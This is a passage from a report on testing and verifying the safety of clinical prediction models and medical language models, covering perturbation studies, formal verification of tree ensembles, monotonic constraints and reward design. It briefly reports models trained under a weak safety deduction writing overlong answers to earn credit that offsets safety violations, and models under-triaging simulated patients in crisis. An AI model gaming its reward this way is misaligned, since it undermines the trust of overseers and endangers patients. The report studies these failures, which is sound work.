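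Pias and colleagues limited each vital sign to the range in the real data, which does not prevent impossible combinations. The constructed patients with several abnormal vital signs lay an average distance of 33.4 from the training data, compared with 12.4 for an ordinary test set. Pias and colleagues accept that this makes poor results somewhat expected, but argue that the cases represent conditions that could really occur. That is fair for a patient whose only abnormal vital sign is very fast breathing, but much less so for a patient with six extreme values picked at random.

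Plausibility filters, such as the one in the intensive-care rule catalogue from Wu and colleagues, discard altered patients whose changed value falls outside absolute physiological limits. But a filter that checks each value separately can't detect conflicts between values, and it can also hide a failure. When Wu and colleagues deliberately reversed the sign of blood pressure in a small trial, the filter rejected every case, so the violation rate was zero even though no test had taken place. They note that this zero does not count as a pass.

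An ordinary patient may also be unlike any in a model's training data. In the pneumonia data, 91% of patients had a heart rate recorded as zero, meaning normal or not measured, and nobody had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. A tester who raised the heart rate from 70 to 110 would be using plausible values that were absent from the training data. A failure on those values would matter, because a hospital that records heart rates differently could enter them.

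### Language models and sicker patients

General language models learn mainly from text, not from clinicians' labels, and that text includes a great deal about which vital signs are dangerous. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, tested whether a model trained this way raises its risk estimate when a patient's measurements worsen. They asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, for the risk that an intensive care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. They then made the breathing measurements worse in 4,545 real cases while keeping the model's previous estimate the same. The estimate rose in 97.3% of cases after a slight worsening and in 99.9% after a severe one. The average rise was 16 percentage points for the slight worsening and 45 for the severe one. Neutral information did not change the estimate.

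That is far better than the mortality models' results, but Qwen3-8B was still a poor predictor, with an AUC of about 0.54 on the unaltered patients, where 0.5 is chance. A model's estimates can move in the right direction almost every time and still barely distinguish patients who will need a ventilator from those who won't. Qwen3-8B's estimates also depended heavily on its earlier ones. When Zeng and Zhang changed the previous estimate from 10% to 90% and left the patient's condition alone, the new estimate rose by 26 points. A slight worsening in the patient's condition has a smaller effect than this, so an earlier estimate that was too low could hide the worsening.

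*DeVisE* (Zurdo Tagliabue, Oss Boll and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test on eight language models. It changed one vital sign or demographic detail at a time in 1,001 intensive care notes, producing 166,731 altered versions. Its scale measures how far a value lies from normal in either direction, so it allows for risk that rises at both extremes. The models differed widely in how consistently they adjusted their predictions, and ordinary accuracy scores did not show those differences. Some of the altered patients are implausible, with heart rates as low as one beat a minute.

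Written vignettes are closer to how people use these models. In January 2026, Harada (2026), *Persona Routing Associated With Fewer Safety and Monotonicity Violations*, tested GPT-5.2 Pro twice on each of 28 invented emergencies and eight pairs of patients in which the second was sicker, for example with shock or low oxygen. One set of prompts told the model to act as an emergency doctor who values efficiency and orders few tests, and another told it to act as one who puts safety first. The model failed 10 of 16 paired comparisons (62.5%) with the efficiency prompts and none with the safety prompts. With so few comparisons, the true failure rate with the safety prompts could still be as high as 19%.

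Harada counted a failure if the model chose a less urgent plan for the sicker patient than for the healthier one. Harada also counted a failure if the sicker patient's plan fell below a preset minimum or left out a required action, even if it was no less urgent than the healthier patient's. Most of the failures in the 62.5% broke these threshold rules, so the figure does not mean that the model usually chose a less urgent plan for the sicker patient. Harada wrote the scoring rules, and no clinicians checked the results.

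Harada reports that the efficient prompt, when it also imposed time pressure, led to a dangerous treatment error in 8 of 56 runs, or 14.3%. This figure understates the failure rate because the safety rules covered only four of the 28 emergencies, such as a suspected burst aneurysm, for which the model must not recommend blood thinners. With two runs per emergency, the rules applied to eight runs, and the reported average severity matches a failure in all eight. The violation rate where the rules applied was therefore 100%. The efficient prompt produced no such errors without time pressure, so developers should retest a model after changing even a few words of its prompt.

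### The same patient described differently

*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) describes a 240-case test that keeps the clinical facts essentially the same but adds irrelevant detail or emotional language, or puts events out of order. The second patient is no sicker than the first, so the right answer should not change. Shen and colleagues tested seven models between December 2025 and January 2026, and another language model graded most of the answers.

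The hardest change was having the patient contradict the evidence, such as by denying drinking when blood tests point to alcohol damage. The table shows the results for these 40 cases.

| Model | Correct without the contradiction | Correct with it | Right answers lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 33 | 29 | 9 |
| DeepSeek | 34 | 38 | 2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 39 | 35 | 4 |
| Qwen3-Max | 40 | 34 | 6 |
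| Qwen3-32B, compressed | 38 | 37 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 33 | 26 | 9 |
| Qwen3-8B with medical training | 28 | 20 | 14 |

Shen and colleagues emphasise the last column, which they use to calculate that GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct answers. But GPT-5 also corrected five wrong answers, so its net loss was four cases, the same as Gemini 3 Pro's. The compressed model looks very stable here, but it extracted much less information than the large models when a description contained irrelevant detail. As with the flat risk curves, an answer may stay the same because the model has extracted little information about the patient.

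The last two rows are the most relevant to models that learn from clinical material. Extra training on medical conversations and exam questions made Qwen3-8B worse both with and without the contradiction. When patients described their symptoms in everyday language, the medical version also lost 10 of its 34 correct judgements about the most urgent problem, compared with 8 of 38 for the original. This counts against assuming that such training makes a model safer, but it doesn't show that medical training is harmful in general, because the test covered only one small model and one mixture of training data.

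Testers can't always tell which details should leave the answer unchanged. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026) added social details to triage cases. In one model, mentioning safety concerns at home changed the assigned urgency in 34.7% of cases, nearly always upwards, which may be appropriate. But mentioning that the home was safe also changed it in 17.9%. Tests that compare a patient with a sicker version of the same patient also need a harmless change like this for comparison, and Harada's study didn't include one.

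Some models may make little use of much of what a patient tells them. In *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026), removing any one of three parts of a triage conversation made no clear difference to a GPT model's results. A sign of deterioration in one of those parts might not have changed the results either.

Most tests of the newest models have not compared a model's answers for a patient with its answers for a sicker version of the same patient. *KlinikeBench* (2026) instead required a correct diagnosis, a complete set of clinical actions and every essential question to the patient. Claude Opus 5.5 met all three requirements in 28.8% of attempts and GPT-6 Astra in 24.3%. Leaving out an essential action or question can itself be a safety failure.

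## Formal verification: checking every possible input

Formal verification can determine whether a model obeys a written rule for every input in a stated range, including patients no tester thought to try. It works well on models built from decision trees, and it can find violations that very large numbers of ordinary tests miss. Researchers have rarely applied it to medical risk models, and the closest examples do not check a clinical safety rule on a model trained on clinicians' labels.

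### From testing to proof

Instead of running the trained model on one patient at a time, verification treats it as a formula. Take the rule that the model must not rate a patient with an oxygen saturation below 90% as non-urgent. If $f(x)$ is the model's urgency score, and a score above zero means urgent, the rule is

$$\text{for every } x \text{ in } X:\quad \text{saturation}(x) < 90 \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) > 0$$

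Here $X$ is the range of inputs that the proof should cover, such as ages from 18 to 110. One exception is enough to break the rule, so a program called a solver searches $X$ for a patient with

$$\text{saturation}(x) < 90 \quad \text{and} \quad f(x) \le 0$$

If the solver finds such a patient, it returns that patient as a counterexample. If it finds that the two conditions contradict each other throughout $X$, it reports that no such patient exists, which proves the rule. If it runs out of time first, the rule is neither proved nor disproved.

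### A worked example with two trees

Suppose an invented triage model adds the scores of two small trees.

- Tree 1 gives −1.0 if oxygen saturation is 92% or above. Below 92%, it gives +0.5 if the patient takes fewer than 22 breaths a minute and +2.0 otherwise.
- Tree 2 gives +0.6 if the patient takes 25 or more breaths a minute. Below 25, it gives −0.8 to patients under 40 and +0.4 to everyone else.

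The rule applies only to patients with a saturation below 90%, so tree 1 must give +0.5 or +2.0. Tree 2 does not use saturation and can give any of its three scores, which leaves six combinations.

| Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Total | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +0.5 (under 22 breaths) | −0.8 (under 25 breaths, under 40 years) | −0.3 | breaks the rule |
| +0.5 (under 22 breaths) | +0.4 (under 25 breaths, 40 or older) | +0.9 | obeys |
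| +0.5 (under 22 breaths) | +0.6 (25 or more breaths) | | impossible |
| +2.0 (22 or more breaths) | −0.8 (under 25 breaths, under 40 years) | +1.2 | obeys |
| +2.0 (22 or more breaths) | +0.4 (under 25 breaths, 40 or older) | +2.4 | obeys |
| +2.0 (22 or more breaths) | +0.6 (25 or more breaths) | +2.6 | obeys |

A 30-year-old with a saturation of 80% who takes 8 breaths a minute is a counterexample. An opioid overdose can look like this, because opioids slow breathing. If retraining raised tree 2's lowest score from −0.8 to −0.4, the lowest total would be +0.1. These few additions would then prove the rule for every patient with a saturation below 90%.

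The original model breaks the threshold rule even though it obeys a monotonicity rule for the same measurement. When saturation drops below 92%, tree 1's score rises and tree 2's stays the same, so falling saturation never lowers the total, but the increase isn't always large enough to satisfy the threshold rule.

For a monotonicity rule, the solver searches for two patients who are identical except that one is sicker, and where the model gives the sicker one a lower risk. The formula must contain the model twice, once for each patient, which roughly doubles its size.

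### How running time grows

Tree ensembles suit this method because they divide all possible patients into a finite number of groups, and everyone in a group gets the same score. The number of groups can still be enormous. *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) notes that $B$ trees of depth $d$ have up to $2^{d \cdot B}$ combinations of leaves. For 100 trees of depth 5, that is $2^{500}$. Many combinations are impossible, like the one in the third row of the table, and a good solver rules out large numbers of them at once.

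Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's own tool works through the possible combinations one by one. They ran it on models that predict collisions between vehicles from six inputs. Checking 25 boosted trees of depth 5 (the kind XGBoost builds) took 2 seconds, and checking a random forest of 25 trees of depth 20 took 42 minutes. After they retrained that forest on noisier data, the same check took almost 15 hours, so the number and depth of the trees only roughly predict how long a check takes. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) also found that the time grew exponentially with model size, and that random forests took roughly ten times as long as boosted trees.

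More recent tools handle larger models. *Glitches in Decision Tree Ensemble Models* (Chandra, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that its tool can usually check models with up to 1,000 trees and hundreds of inputs within about an hour and a half. Speed depends heavily on the solver. For a diabetes model with 20 trees, one solver took 0.8 seconds per input on average and another took 19 minutes. The paper also proves that the problem its tool solves is NP-complete even for trees of depth 4, so no known method is fast for every model.

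*Silas* (Bride, Hóu and colleagues, 2019) checks each tree separately, which takes less computation. If every tree obeys the rule, so does a model that combines their yes-or-no predictions. The tool checked 1,000 trees of depth 32 in less than 20 minutes. But this method can reject a model that obeys the rule. It would reject the repaired version of the worked example, because tree 2 on its own still gives some patients with low saturation a negative score.

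Neural networks are harder to verify because a network with $n$ ReLU units has up to $2^n$ patterns of active and inactive units, and the output can vary within each pattern. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani describe early successes, including one with a 300-unit network for avoiding aircraft collisions. By 2019, some methods could handle thousands of units. The field now has a competition, and *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites the results of the sixth, from 2025.

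Much of this research concerns only whether small changes to one given input can change the output. A safety rule covers every patient who meets the trigger, so the solver has to search the whole input space. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (Naik, Garg and colleagues, 2026) describes recent attempts to do this for neural networks. One method approximates the network's final step, another removes units that stay inactive, and a third leaves some inputs undecided when it stops. A full proof of a safety rule therefore seems realistic for a small network that processes a few vital signs, but much less so for a large one that processes scans. For language models, researchers more often check each answer as the model produces it.

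### What constraints fixed in an earthquake model

The clearest demonstration on tree models comes from earthquake engineering. In *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, Kumar (2026) studied models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The models were trained on data from 7,291 sites in the 2011 Christchurch earthquake. The labels were based on how far the ground actually moved, so they are equivalent to outcome labels in medicine. The four inputs are groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face (an open edge such as a river bank), slope and strength of shaking.

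Kumar wrote four rules:

- **Threshold:** if the groundwater is deeper than 5 metres, the model must not predict sliding.
- **Monotonicity:** stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk.
- **Compound:** if the site is more than 2.5 km from a free face and the shaking is weak, the model must not predict sliding.
- **Compound, flat ground only:** the same, but only where the ground is almost flat.

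The models were XGBoost and explainable boosting machines (EBMs). EBMs have the same additive form as the pneumonia model that predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Some versions had monotonic constraints, which stop the predicted risk from moving the wrong way as an input changes. Each model got the same result on both compound rules, so the table combines them.

| Model | Inputs with a constraint | Accuracy | Threshold rule | Monotonicity rule | Compound rules |
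| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| XGBoost | none | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken |
| XGBoost | groundwater, distance, shaking | 69.3% | broken | proved | broken |
| EBM | none | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken |
| EBM | shaking | 70.5% | broken | proved | broken |
| EBM | all four | 67.2% | broken | proved | proved |

The constraints always fixed violations of the monotonicity rule but never those of the threshold rule. As in the worked example, this is because a constraint controls the direction in which the score moves, not whether it ends up above or below zero. Constraints on single inputs cannot express a compound rule either, as Kumar argues. The last model obeyed both compound rules anyway, but Kumar needed the solver to establish that. The constraints also reduced accuracy by about 10 to 13 percentage points.

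If a model is monotonic in every input, checking a threshold rule hardly requires a solver. Testing the least alarming patient who meets the rule's trigger is enough, because the model must assign every other such patient at least as high a risk. Few clinical models can be monotonic in every input, because most vital signs are dangerous when too high or too low.

Kumar also tested the unconstrained XGBoost model the ordinary way, on 1.6 billion evenly spaced combinations of inputs, and found no violation of the compound rule. The solver found one in 0.19 seconds. The violations were on nearly flat ground between 2.500 and 2.505 km from a free face, a strip that fell between the test points. This counterexample is minor, though, because the strip extends only five metres past a cut-off that Kumar chose. The threshold violation is more serious because the model broke that rule at every cut-off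 Kumar tried, from 3 to 6 metres.

Only four sites in the data triggered the compound rule, and none of them had a landslide. The model's violations of that rule were therefore introduced rather than inherited, as this report uses those terms.

### From one counterexample to the size of the problem

A single counterexample does not show how severe a model's violations can be, because a solver normally stops at the first one it finds, which need not be the worst. Kumar's claim that the last model broke the threshold rule only by a thin margin is based on one counterexample, which the model gave a 50.3% chance of sliding. The unconstrained XGBoost model gave one counterexample to the same rule a 52% chance and another a 91% chance.

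Kumar also tried SHAP on the 91% case. SHAP is a popular method that estimates how much each input contributed to a prediction, and it ranked groundwater depth last of the four inputs. An engineer who read that explanation would have seen a site with strong shaking and a steep slope, and might well have accepted the prediction.

A counterexample does not show how common violations are either. Naik and colleagues developed a tool that estimates how many of a tree model's input groups contain a case where changing chosen inputs, such as race or age, alters the output too much. The estimate has a guaranteed limit on its error, and they tested the tool on ensembles of 10 to 100 trees. A similar count for safety rules would be useful, but it would not be a violation rate, because some groups contain many patients and others contain none.

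*Formal Verification of Decision-Tree Ensemble Model and Detection of its Violating-input-value Ranges* (Sato, Kuruma and colleagues, 2019) widens each counterexample into a range of inputs that surrounds the violations. A filter can then send any case in that range to separate software instead of the model. Sato and colleagues tried this on house prices. In a hospital, the filter could send patients in that range to a clinician, including some whom the model would have rated correctly.

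### Medical risk models

Researchers have published little verification of medical risk models. The closest example is by Chandra and colleagues, who searched for "glitches", places where a model's score falls and then rises, or rises and then falls, as one measurement increases slightly. A glitch breaks any monotonicity rule for that measurement, whether the rule requires the score to rise or to fall.

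They trained an XGBoost model on measurements of sampled cells to predict whether a breast lump was malignant. They do not say who made the diagnoses used as labels. One input was the average number of indentations in the cells' outlines, and more indentations usually suggest cancer. As this value rose from 0.0507 to 0.0526 and then 0.0539, with the other inputs fixed, the predicted likelihood of cancer fell from 0.80 to 0.29, then rose to 0.71. Three cancer specialists independently confirmed that this was an anomaly.

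The solver found glitches in 11 of this model's 22 inputs and established that the other 11 had none above a small minimum size. It also found them in all three inputs of a heart failure model and all eight inputs of a diabetes model. A second diabetes model, which its developers had trained to resist small changes in the input, still had glitches in six of the eight.

Other medical work does not verify a learned model. Bride and colleagues used diabetes data to show how their tool explains a model but tested its verification on used-car sales. Hekmatnejad, Simms and Fainekos (2019), in *Model Checking Clinical Decision Support Systems Using SMT*, applied a solver to seven sets of clinical decision rules written by people. One set included a condition that required the patient to be both at most 18 and at least 50 years old.

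Since KATE is an XGBoost model too, a solver could in principle check it against the blood pressure rule.

### The limits of the rule and the input range

No patient could have the measurements in the breast cancer glitch, which is a serious weakness of the example. One of the fixed inputs is a standard error of −0.6, but standard errors cannot be negative. The average area of the largest cells is also smaller than the average area of all the cells. The three specialists were right that the model behaves oddly on these inputs, but the example does not show that it would misjudge a real patient.

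Solvers produce such cases whenever the stated input range allows them. Limiting each measurement to plausible values would remove the negative error but not the contradictory areas, so the query also needs constraints on how the measurements relate to each other. For KATE, it would need a constraint that a dangerous vital sign raises the count of vital signs in a risk zone. Otherwise the solver could return a patient with a dangerously fast heart rate and a count of zero.

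A range can also be too narrow, and then the proof does not cover patients outside it. Kumar's range excluded two unusual sites of the 7,291, which hardly matters for a study of method. In a hospital, though, the patients with the most unusual measurements may be the sickest. Missing values also need attention, because a proof that covers every possible saturation does not cover a patient with no recorded saturation.

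The proof also covers only the rule as written. The model in the worked example could pass the check for saturations below 90% and still rate a patient at 90% as non-urgent. A worse mistake is a trigger that no patient can meet. If a safety rule applied only to patients who are both under 18 and over 50, a solver would report that every model obeys it, because no patient could break it. Developers should therefore first confirm that some patient can meet the trigger.

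Finally, the solver checks a translation of the model rather than the software the hospital runs. Kumar had to match how XGBoost rounds numbers and include a starting score that XGBoost stores separately from its trees, since omitting it would have shifted every prediction. Developers can easily catch a false counterexample by running it through the real model, but a false proof is harder to catch because it doesn't give them a specific input to test.

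### Checking a sepsis treatment policy

The audit of the AI Clinician could not show what would have happened to patients if the program had treated them from the start. Model checking can calculate this if someone supplies a model of how patients respond. That model lists the conditions a patient can be in and, for each treatment, the probability of moving from one condition to another.

Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, includes a small example. In the first condition, treatment A leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to a second condition with probability 0.7. Treatment B leads to the second condition with probability 0.4 and to death with probability 0.6. Patients in the second condition survive with probability 0.8. The highest and lowest possible chances of survival are then

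$$0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.86 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 0.4 \times 0.8 = 0.32$$

and every treatment policy must fall between them.

The tool COOL-MC does such calculations for much larger models and for policies learned by neural networks. Gross applied it to a patient model that Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas published in *ICU-Sepsis* (2024). This model condenses the records of about 17,000 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III into 716 conditions. At each step, the policy chooses one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses.

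Gross wrote the queries in a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For example,

$$P_{\max}(\neg\,\text{high SOFA} \;\; \mathcal{U} \;\; \text{survived})$$

is the highest probability, under any policy, that a patient avoids a high SOFA score until survival. SOFA measures organ failure, and "high" means the top quarter of the scores. "Low" blood pressure similarly means the bottom quarter, not a clinical limit.

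| Event | Lowest probability under any policy | Highest probability under any policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Survival | 63.3% | 87.5% |
| Survival without ever having a high SOFA score | 29.9% | 46.7% |
| High SOFA score and high lactate together | 20.5% | 41.5% |
| High SOFA score at some point | 44.3% | not reported |
| Low blood pressure at some point | 52.7% | not reported |

The lowest survival figure suggests a flaw in the patient model. In the model, 63% of patients survive even when a policy chooses the most harmful treatment at every step, which is hard to believe of real sepsis. The flaw probably arises because doctors rarely give obviously harmful treatments, so the records contain little evidence of their effects.

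Gross then trained a neural network to choose treatments. It first learned by behavioural cloning, which means imitating recorded decisions. These decisions came from the best policy that the model checker had calculated, not from doctors. In a second stage, a safeguard replaced every suboptimal choice with an optimal one. Clinicians influenced the policy only indirectly, because their treatments between 2001 and 2012 produced the records behind the patient model. The study is therefore very weak evidence about models that learn from clinicians' labels.

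The finished policy had a survival probability of 87.5%, the highest possible in the patient model. But it relied mainly on one of its 47 inputs, the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Removing this input reduced survival more than removing any other, and it was the most important input in 93.4% of conditions. Gross suspects that the network learned to continue or adjust the last dose instead of responding to the patient's state, which could fail in patients unlike those in the model.

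That worry is reasonable, but the network may have used the previous dose simply as a convenient way to identify the 716 fixed sets of measurements, which were all it ever saw. It could get a perfect score by telling them apart in any way that worked. In either case, the survival figure did not reveal the problem, and Gross found it with methods for explaining networks, not through the proof itself.

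Gross suggests that the same tool could calculate how often a policy withholds vasopressors from patients with low blood pressure, a behavior close to one of the hazards in the AI Clinician audit. The study does not report that figure, so it does not show whether the policy it analyzes obeys a rule against this behavior.

Any answer would also depend on the patient model. The 716 conditions and 25 treatments make 17,900 combinations, more than the number of patients, so some probabilities must be estimated from very few cases, yet the calculation treats them all as exact. If doctors gave high doses mainly to patients who were sicker than their records showed, the model may also make those doses look more harmful than they are. Choudhary and colleagues warn against using conclusions from ICU-Sepsis to guide medical practice.

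## Experiments that build the rule into training

Developers can build a safety rule into training instead of relying on the model to learn it from labels. Monotonic constraints guarantee that a prediction only rises, or only falls, as a given input increases, and they reduce accuracy only slightly when the rule fits the data. Penalties and rewards can express almost any rule, but they only make violations rarer. In the best language model experiments, they cut unsafe outputs by more than half but did not eliminate them. Most of the models in these experiments learned from patient outcomes or general text, not from clinicians' labels.

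### How a boosted tree can guarantee a monotonicity rule

XGBoost builds each tree by trying many possible splits and keeping the one that most reduces the loss. Suppose a developer requires that predicted risk never falls as lactate rises. When the algorithm tests splitting a group of patients at a lactate of 2, it calculates the score each side would get. If the high-lactate side would score lower, the algorithm rejects the split, however much it would reduce the loss.

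Later splits could still undo this order. Say the low-lactate side scores 0.2 and the high-lactate side 0.6. If the tree then divides the low-lactate side by age, its older patients might score 0.9, more than similar patients with high lactate. To prevent this, the algorithm sets a limit halfway between the two scores, at 0.4. Every later leaf must score at most 0.4 on the low side and at least 0.4 on the high side. *What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) describes this combination of refused splits and bounded leaves in XGBoost and a similar program, LightGBM. A third program, CatBoost, adjusts the leaf scores in each round of training.

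A patient and a copy of that patient with higher lactate follow the same path down a tree unless a split on lactate separates them. Such a split sends the original to the low side and the copy to the high side, so the copy cannot score lower. Since this is true of every tree, it is also true of their sum, and converting the sum into a probability keeps the order. The guarantee therefore covers every possible patient and needs no solver.

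But a constraint on one input covers changes in that input only. In KATE, a drop in a patient's blood pressure can also raise the count of vital signs in a risk zone, and a constraint on blood pressure does not control the effect of that count. A constraint also does not guarantee that the model obeys a threshold rule.

### Prostate cancer survival

Vallon and colleagues tested these constraints on 85,432 American patients who had surgery or radiation for prostate cancer diagnosed in 2004 or 2005. The label was an outcome, whether the patient was alive ten years after treatment, and 74.9% were. They excluded patients who were alive at their last recorded contact if that contact was less than ten years after treatment. Partly because of such exclusions, the group was somewhat healthier than patients in the full database.

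The rules came from a survey of five clinicians, who said how a rise in each of the model's inputs would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. When most of them agreed that survival could only improve or only worsen, the researchers discussed that input with their main clinical collaborator. They settled on nine of the 23 inputs: age, other illnesses, four measures of cancer stage, PSA (a blood marker) and two grades for how abnormal the tissue looks. A rise in any of these must never increase predicted survival.

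Vallon and colleagues then trained XGBoost with and without the nine constraints. To look for violations, they set one input to the same value for every test patient, averaged the predictions, and repeated this for each possible value. With 68,345 training patients, the unconstrained model's average predicted survival rose and fell erratically as tumour stage, PSA and one of the tissue grades increased. The constrained model followed the rules. Both had an AUC of 0.77. They report no violation rate, and averages can hide violations, because predicted survival that falls on average may still rise for many individual patients.

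The researchers also varied the amount of training data from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random training sets at each of 18 sizes. The constrained model predicted better than the ordinary model with 100 or 200 patients, where the rules supplied information that the data lacked. With 300 or more, the two models performed about equally well. Their predictions for individual patients grew more alike as the data increased, but the gap levelled off instead of closing, so more data of the same kind did not make the ordinary model obey the rules.

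Vallon and colleagues also ran a randomised experiment on whether clinicians could tell the two models apart. Six clinicians each assessed 36 patients, 216 in all. For each patient, they saw one SHAP chart per model, in random order, showing the five inputs that most influenced that model's prediction. They picked the prediction they thought was better, without knowing how the models differed. They chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), which is no better than chance.

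They did choose it more often when the two charts differed more (p = 0.031). Vallon and colleagues take this as first evidence that clinicians could give feedback for aligning such models. The evidence is weak because the experiment used pairs of models that differed unusually strongly and only one clinician saw each patient. The charts also made monotonicity violations hard to spot, because each described only one version of a patient and detecting a violation requires comparing two. Asking clinicians to review individual predictions is therefore an unreliable way to find this kind of fault.

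### Bladder cancer data that contradict the rule

Constraints have a different effect when the data contradict them. In *Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk*, Abbas, Thomas and colleagues (2026) predicted whether bladder cancer would return in 435 patients from a British trial. The label was again an outcome, in this case recurrence confirmed under the microscope. They took rules for seven of the 18 inputs from published risk systems. For each patient, they worsened one input at a time by one step and recorded how often the predicted risk fell.

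| Input made worse | Tests in which predicted risk fell | Largest fall (percentage points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Carcinoma in situ (a flat, aggressive form) | 90.2% | 20.2 |
| Tumour stage | 74.3% | 21.8 |
| Tumour grade | 74.3% | 17.5 |
| Age | 40.0% | 20.4 |
| Tumour diameter | 26.6% | 6.6 |
| Number of tumours | 19.7% | 11.9 |
| Earlier recurrence rate | 7.6% | 10.8 |

These results are for unconstrained XGBoost, whose predictions moved the wrong way in 47.5% of tests on average, compared with 41.1% for logistic regression. The constraints prevent such movements, so the rate for constrained XGBoost was zero. Its AUC was 0.723 with constraints and 0.718 without. A difference that small could easily be chance, and with 435 patients, a small loss of accuracy could also have gone unnoticed.

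The unconstrained model had learned much of this from the records. Cancer returned in 45.1% of patients at the earliest stage, in 28.4% at the next stage and in 18.8% of those with carcinoma in situ alone. Abbas and colleagues suspect that doctors treated the more dangerous cancers more intensively, as with asthma in the pneumonia model, though they could not separate treatment from severity. The records don't explain every failure. Patients with more tumours did have more recurrences, consistent with the rule, but the model's prediction still moved the wrong way in a fifth of the tests on that input.

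The model almost stopped using stage instead of learning that a higher stage is worse. The data favoured splits that gave higher stages a lower predicted risk, which the constraint ruled out. Of the 18 inputs, stage typically ranked 17th in importance and carcinoma in situ last. Abbas and colleagues call this correct behaviour, because a protective effect created by treatment may disappear in a clinic that treats patients differently. Ignoring stage is probably safer than treating a higher stage as a sign of lower risk, but a model that obeys the rule by barely using stage gives a doctor almost no information about how much a higher stage adds to the risk.

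### Adding a penalty to the loss

Threshold rules, forbidden combinations and neural networks need other methods. The most common is to add a penalty to the loss:

$$\frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(x_i), y_i\big) + \lambda \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{trigger}} v\big(x_j, f(x_j)\big)\right]$$

Here $v$ measures how badly the output breaks the rule for a patient who meets the trigger, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight that violation gets. For the blood pressure rule, $v$ can be the predicted probability that the patient is non-urgent. For a monotonicity rule, it can be $\max(0, f(x) - f(x'))$, where $x'$ is a copy of patient $x$ altered to be sicker.

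A penalty can overrule labels that break the rule. Take the invented young patients with low blood pressure from earlier, 70% of whom the nurses rated non-urgent. If $s$ is the predicted probability of non-urgent, the average loss for this group is

$$-0.7\log s - 0.3\log(1-s) + \lambda s$$

Without a penalty, the best $s$ is 0.70. It falls to 0.58 when $\lambda$ is 0.5, and to 0.45 when $\lambda$ is 1. The model switches from non-urgent to urgent when $\lambda$ passes 0.8, so a smaller penalty changes the probabilities but doesn't remove any violations.

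This is harder when few patients trigger the rule. In the earlier example, five patients with a pressure below 70 have to share a leaf with 15 others. If nurses rated all five urgent but 12 of the others non-urgent, the model gives all 20 a 60% probability of being non-urgent. A penalty on the five changes the rating only when $\lambda$ passes 1.6, and then all 20 patients become urgent. A larger penalty can't make the model distinguish the five from the rest. Collecting more patients like them, or adding an input that marks very low pressure, would help more.

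Unlike a monotonic constraint, a penalty applies only to the cases in the training set. It can make violations rarer, as it did in the AI Clinician and the drug recommenders, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will follow the rule for a new patient.

### Rewarding language models for safe answers

A language model writes text, so developers usually can't constrain its output as they would a risk score. Instead, they have it write several answers to the same question, score each answer partly on whether it follows the safety rules, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

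*ProMedical* uses the reward

$$r = \text{clip}\big(S_1 + \alpha S_2,\; 0,\; 1+\beta\big) - \lambda S_3$$

where $S_1$ is the weighted share of essential medical points that the answer covers, $S_2$ counts extra merits such as empathy, and $S_3$ counts safety violations. The clip keeps the first part between 0 and $1+\beta$. Because $\lambda$ is at least $1+\beta$, one violation cancels everything that an answer can earn.

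That holds only if the reward model detects the violation. Training also compares only the answers that the language model writes, eight per question in this case. A dangerous answer that appears once in a thousand attempts will seldom be among the eight. If all eight contain the same violation, training has no safer answer to reinforce.

The researchers tested what happened to the reward model when they removed parts of the method.

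| Version of the reward model | Safety score | Score on essential medical points |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full | 90.26% | 90.85% |
| Trained without safety examples | 79.20% | 89.80% |
| Safety as an ordinary deduction, not a veto | 82.65% | 91.10% |

*ProMedical* calls the first score safety compliance, but in this test it measures how well the reward model judges other models' answers. Removing the safety examples hardly affected the reward model's judgement of medical content, so a good score for medical knowledge would not have revealed the drop in the safety score.

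The exact sizes are doubtful. Elsewhere, the paper gives the full reward model's safety score as 88.50% or 87.39%, depending on the task, and 90.26% as one of its scores on essential medical points. With the lower figures, removing the safety examples lowered the safety score by 8 or 9 points instead of 11. The paper also reports identical scores for the finished language model and the reward model, which is unlikely because they do different tasks. The language model's reported safety score is 90.26%, compared with 81.50% when training blended all the criteria into one score. The researchers also found that models trained with the ordinary deduction wrote overlong answers, apparently because longer answers earned enough credit to offset their safety violations.

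Schmidgall, Strother and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake*, set the balance differently. They trained Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to conduct first psychiatric interviews by practising on simulated patients. Another language model scored each conversation:

$$R = 3C - \max(\text{critical flags}) - \max(\text{red-team flags}) - E$$

$C$ is clinical quality from 0 to 1, and $E$ covers technical errors and excessive length. The critical flags include unsafe treatments. The red-team flags include missed warning signs and under-triage (failing to send a patient in a life-threatening crisis to urgent care). The researchers then tested the model on 256 new simulated patients designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, for instance by hiding a crisis behind a harmless complaint.

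| Failure | Penalty in training | Before training | After training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treatment unsafe for this patient | 3.0 | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| Missed warning sign of serious harm | 2.0 | 10.9% | 6.2% |
| Under-triage | 1.5 | 30.5% | 12.9% |

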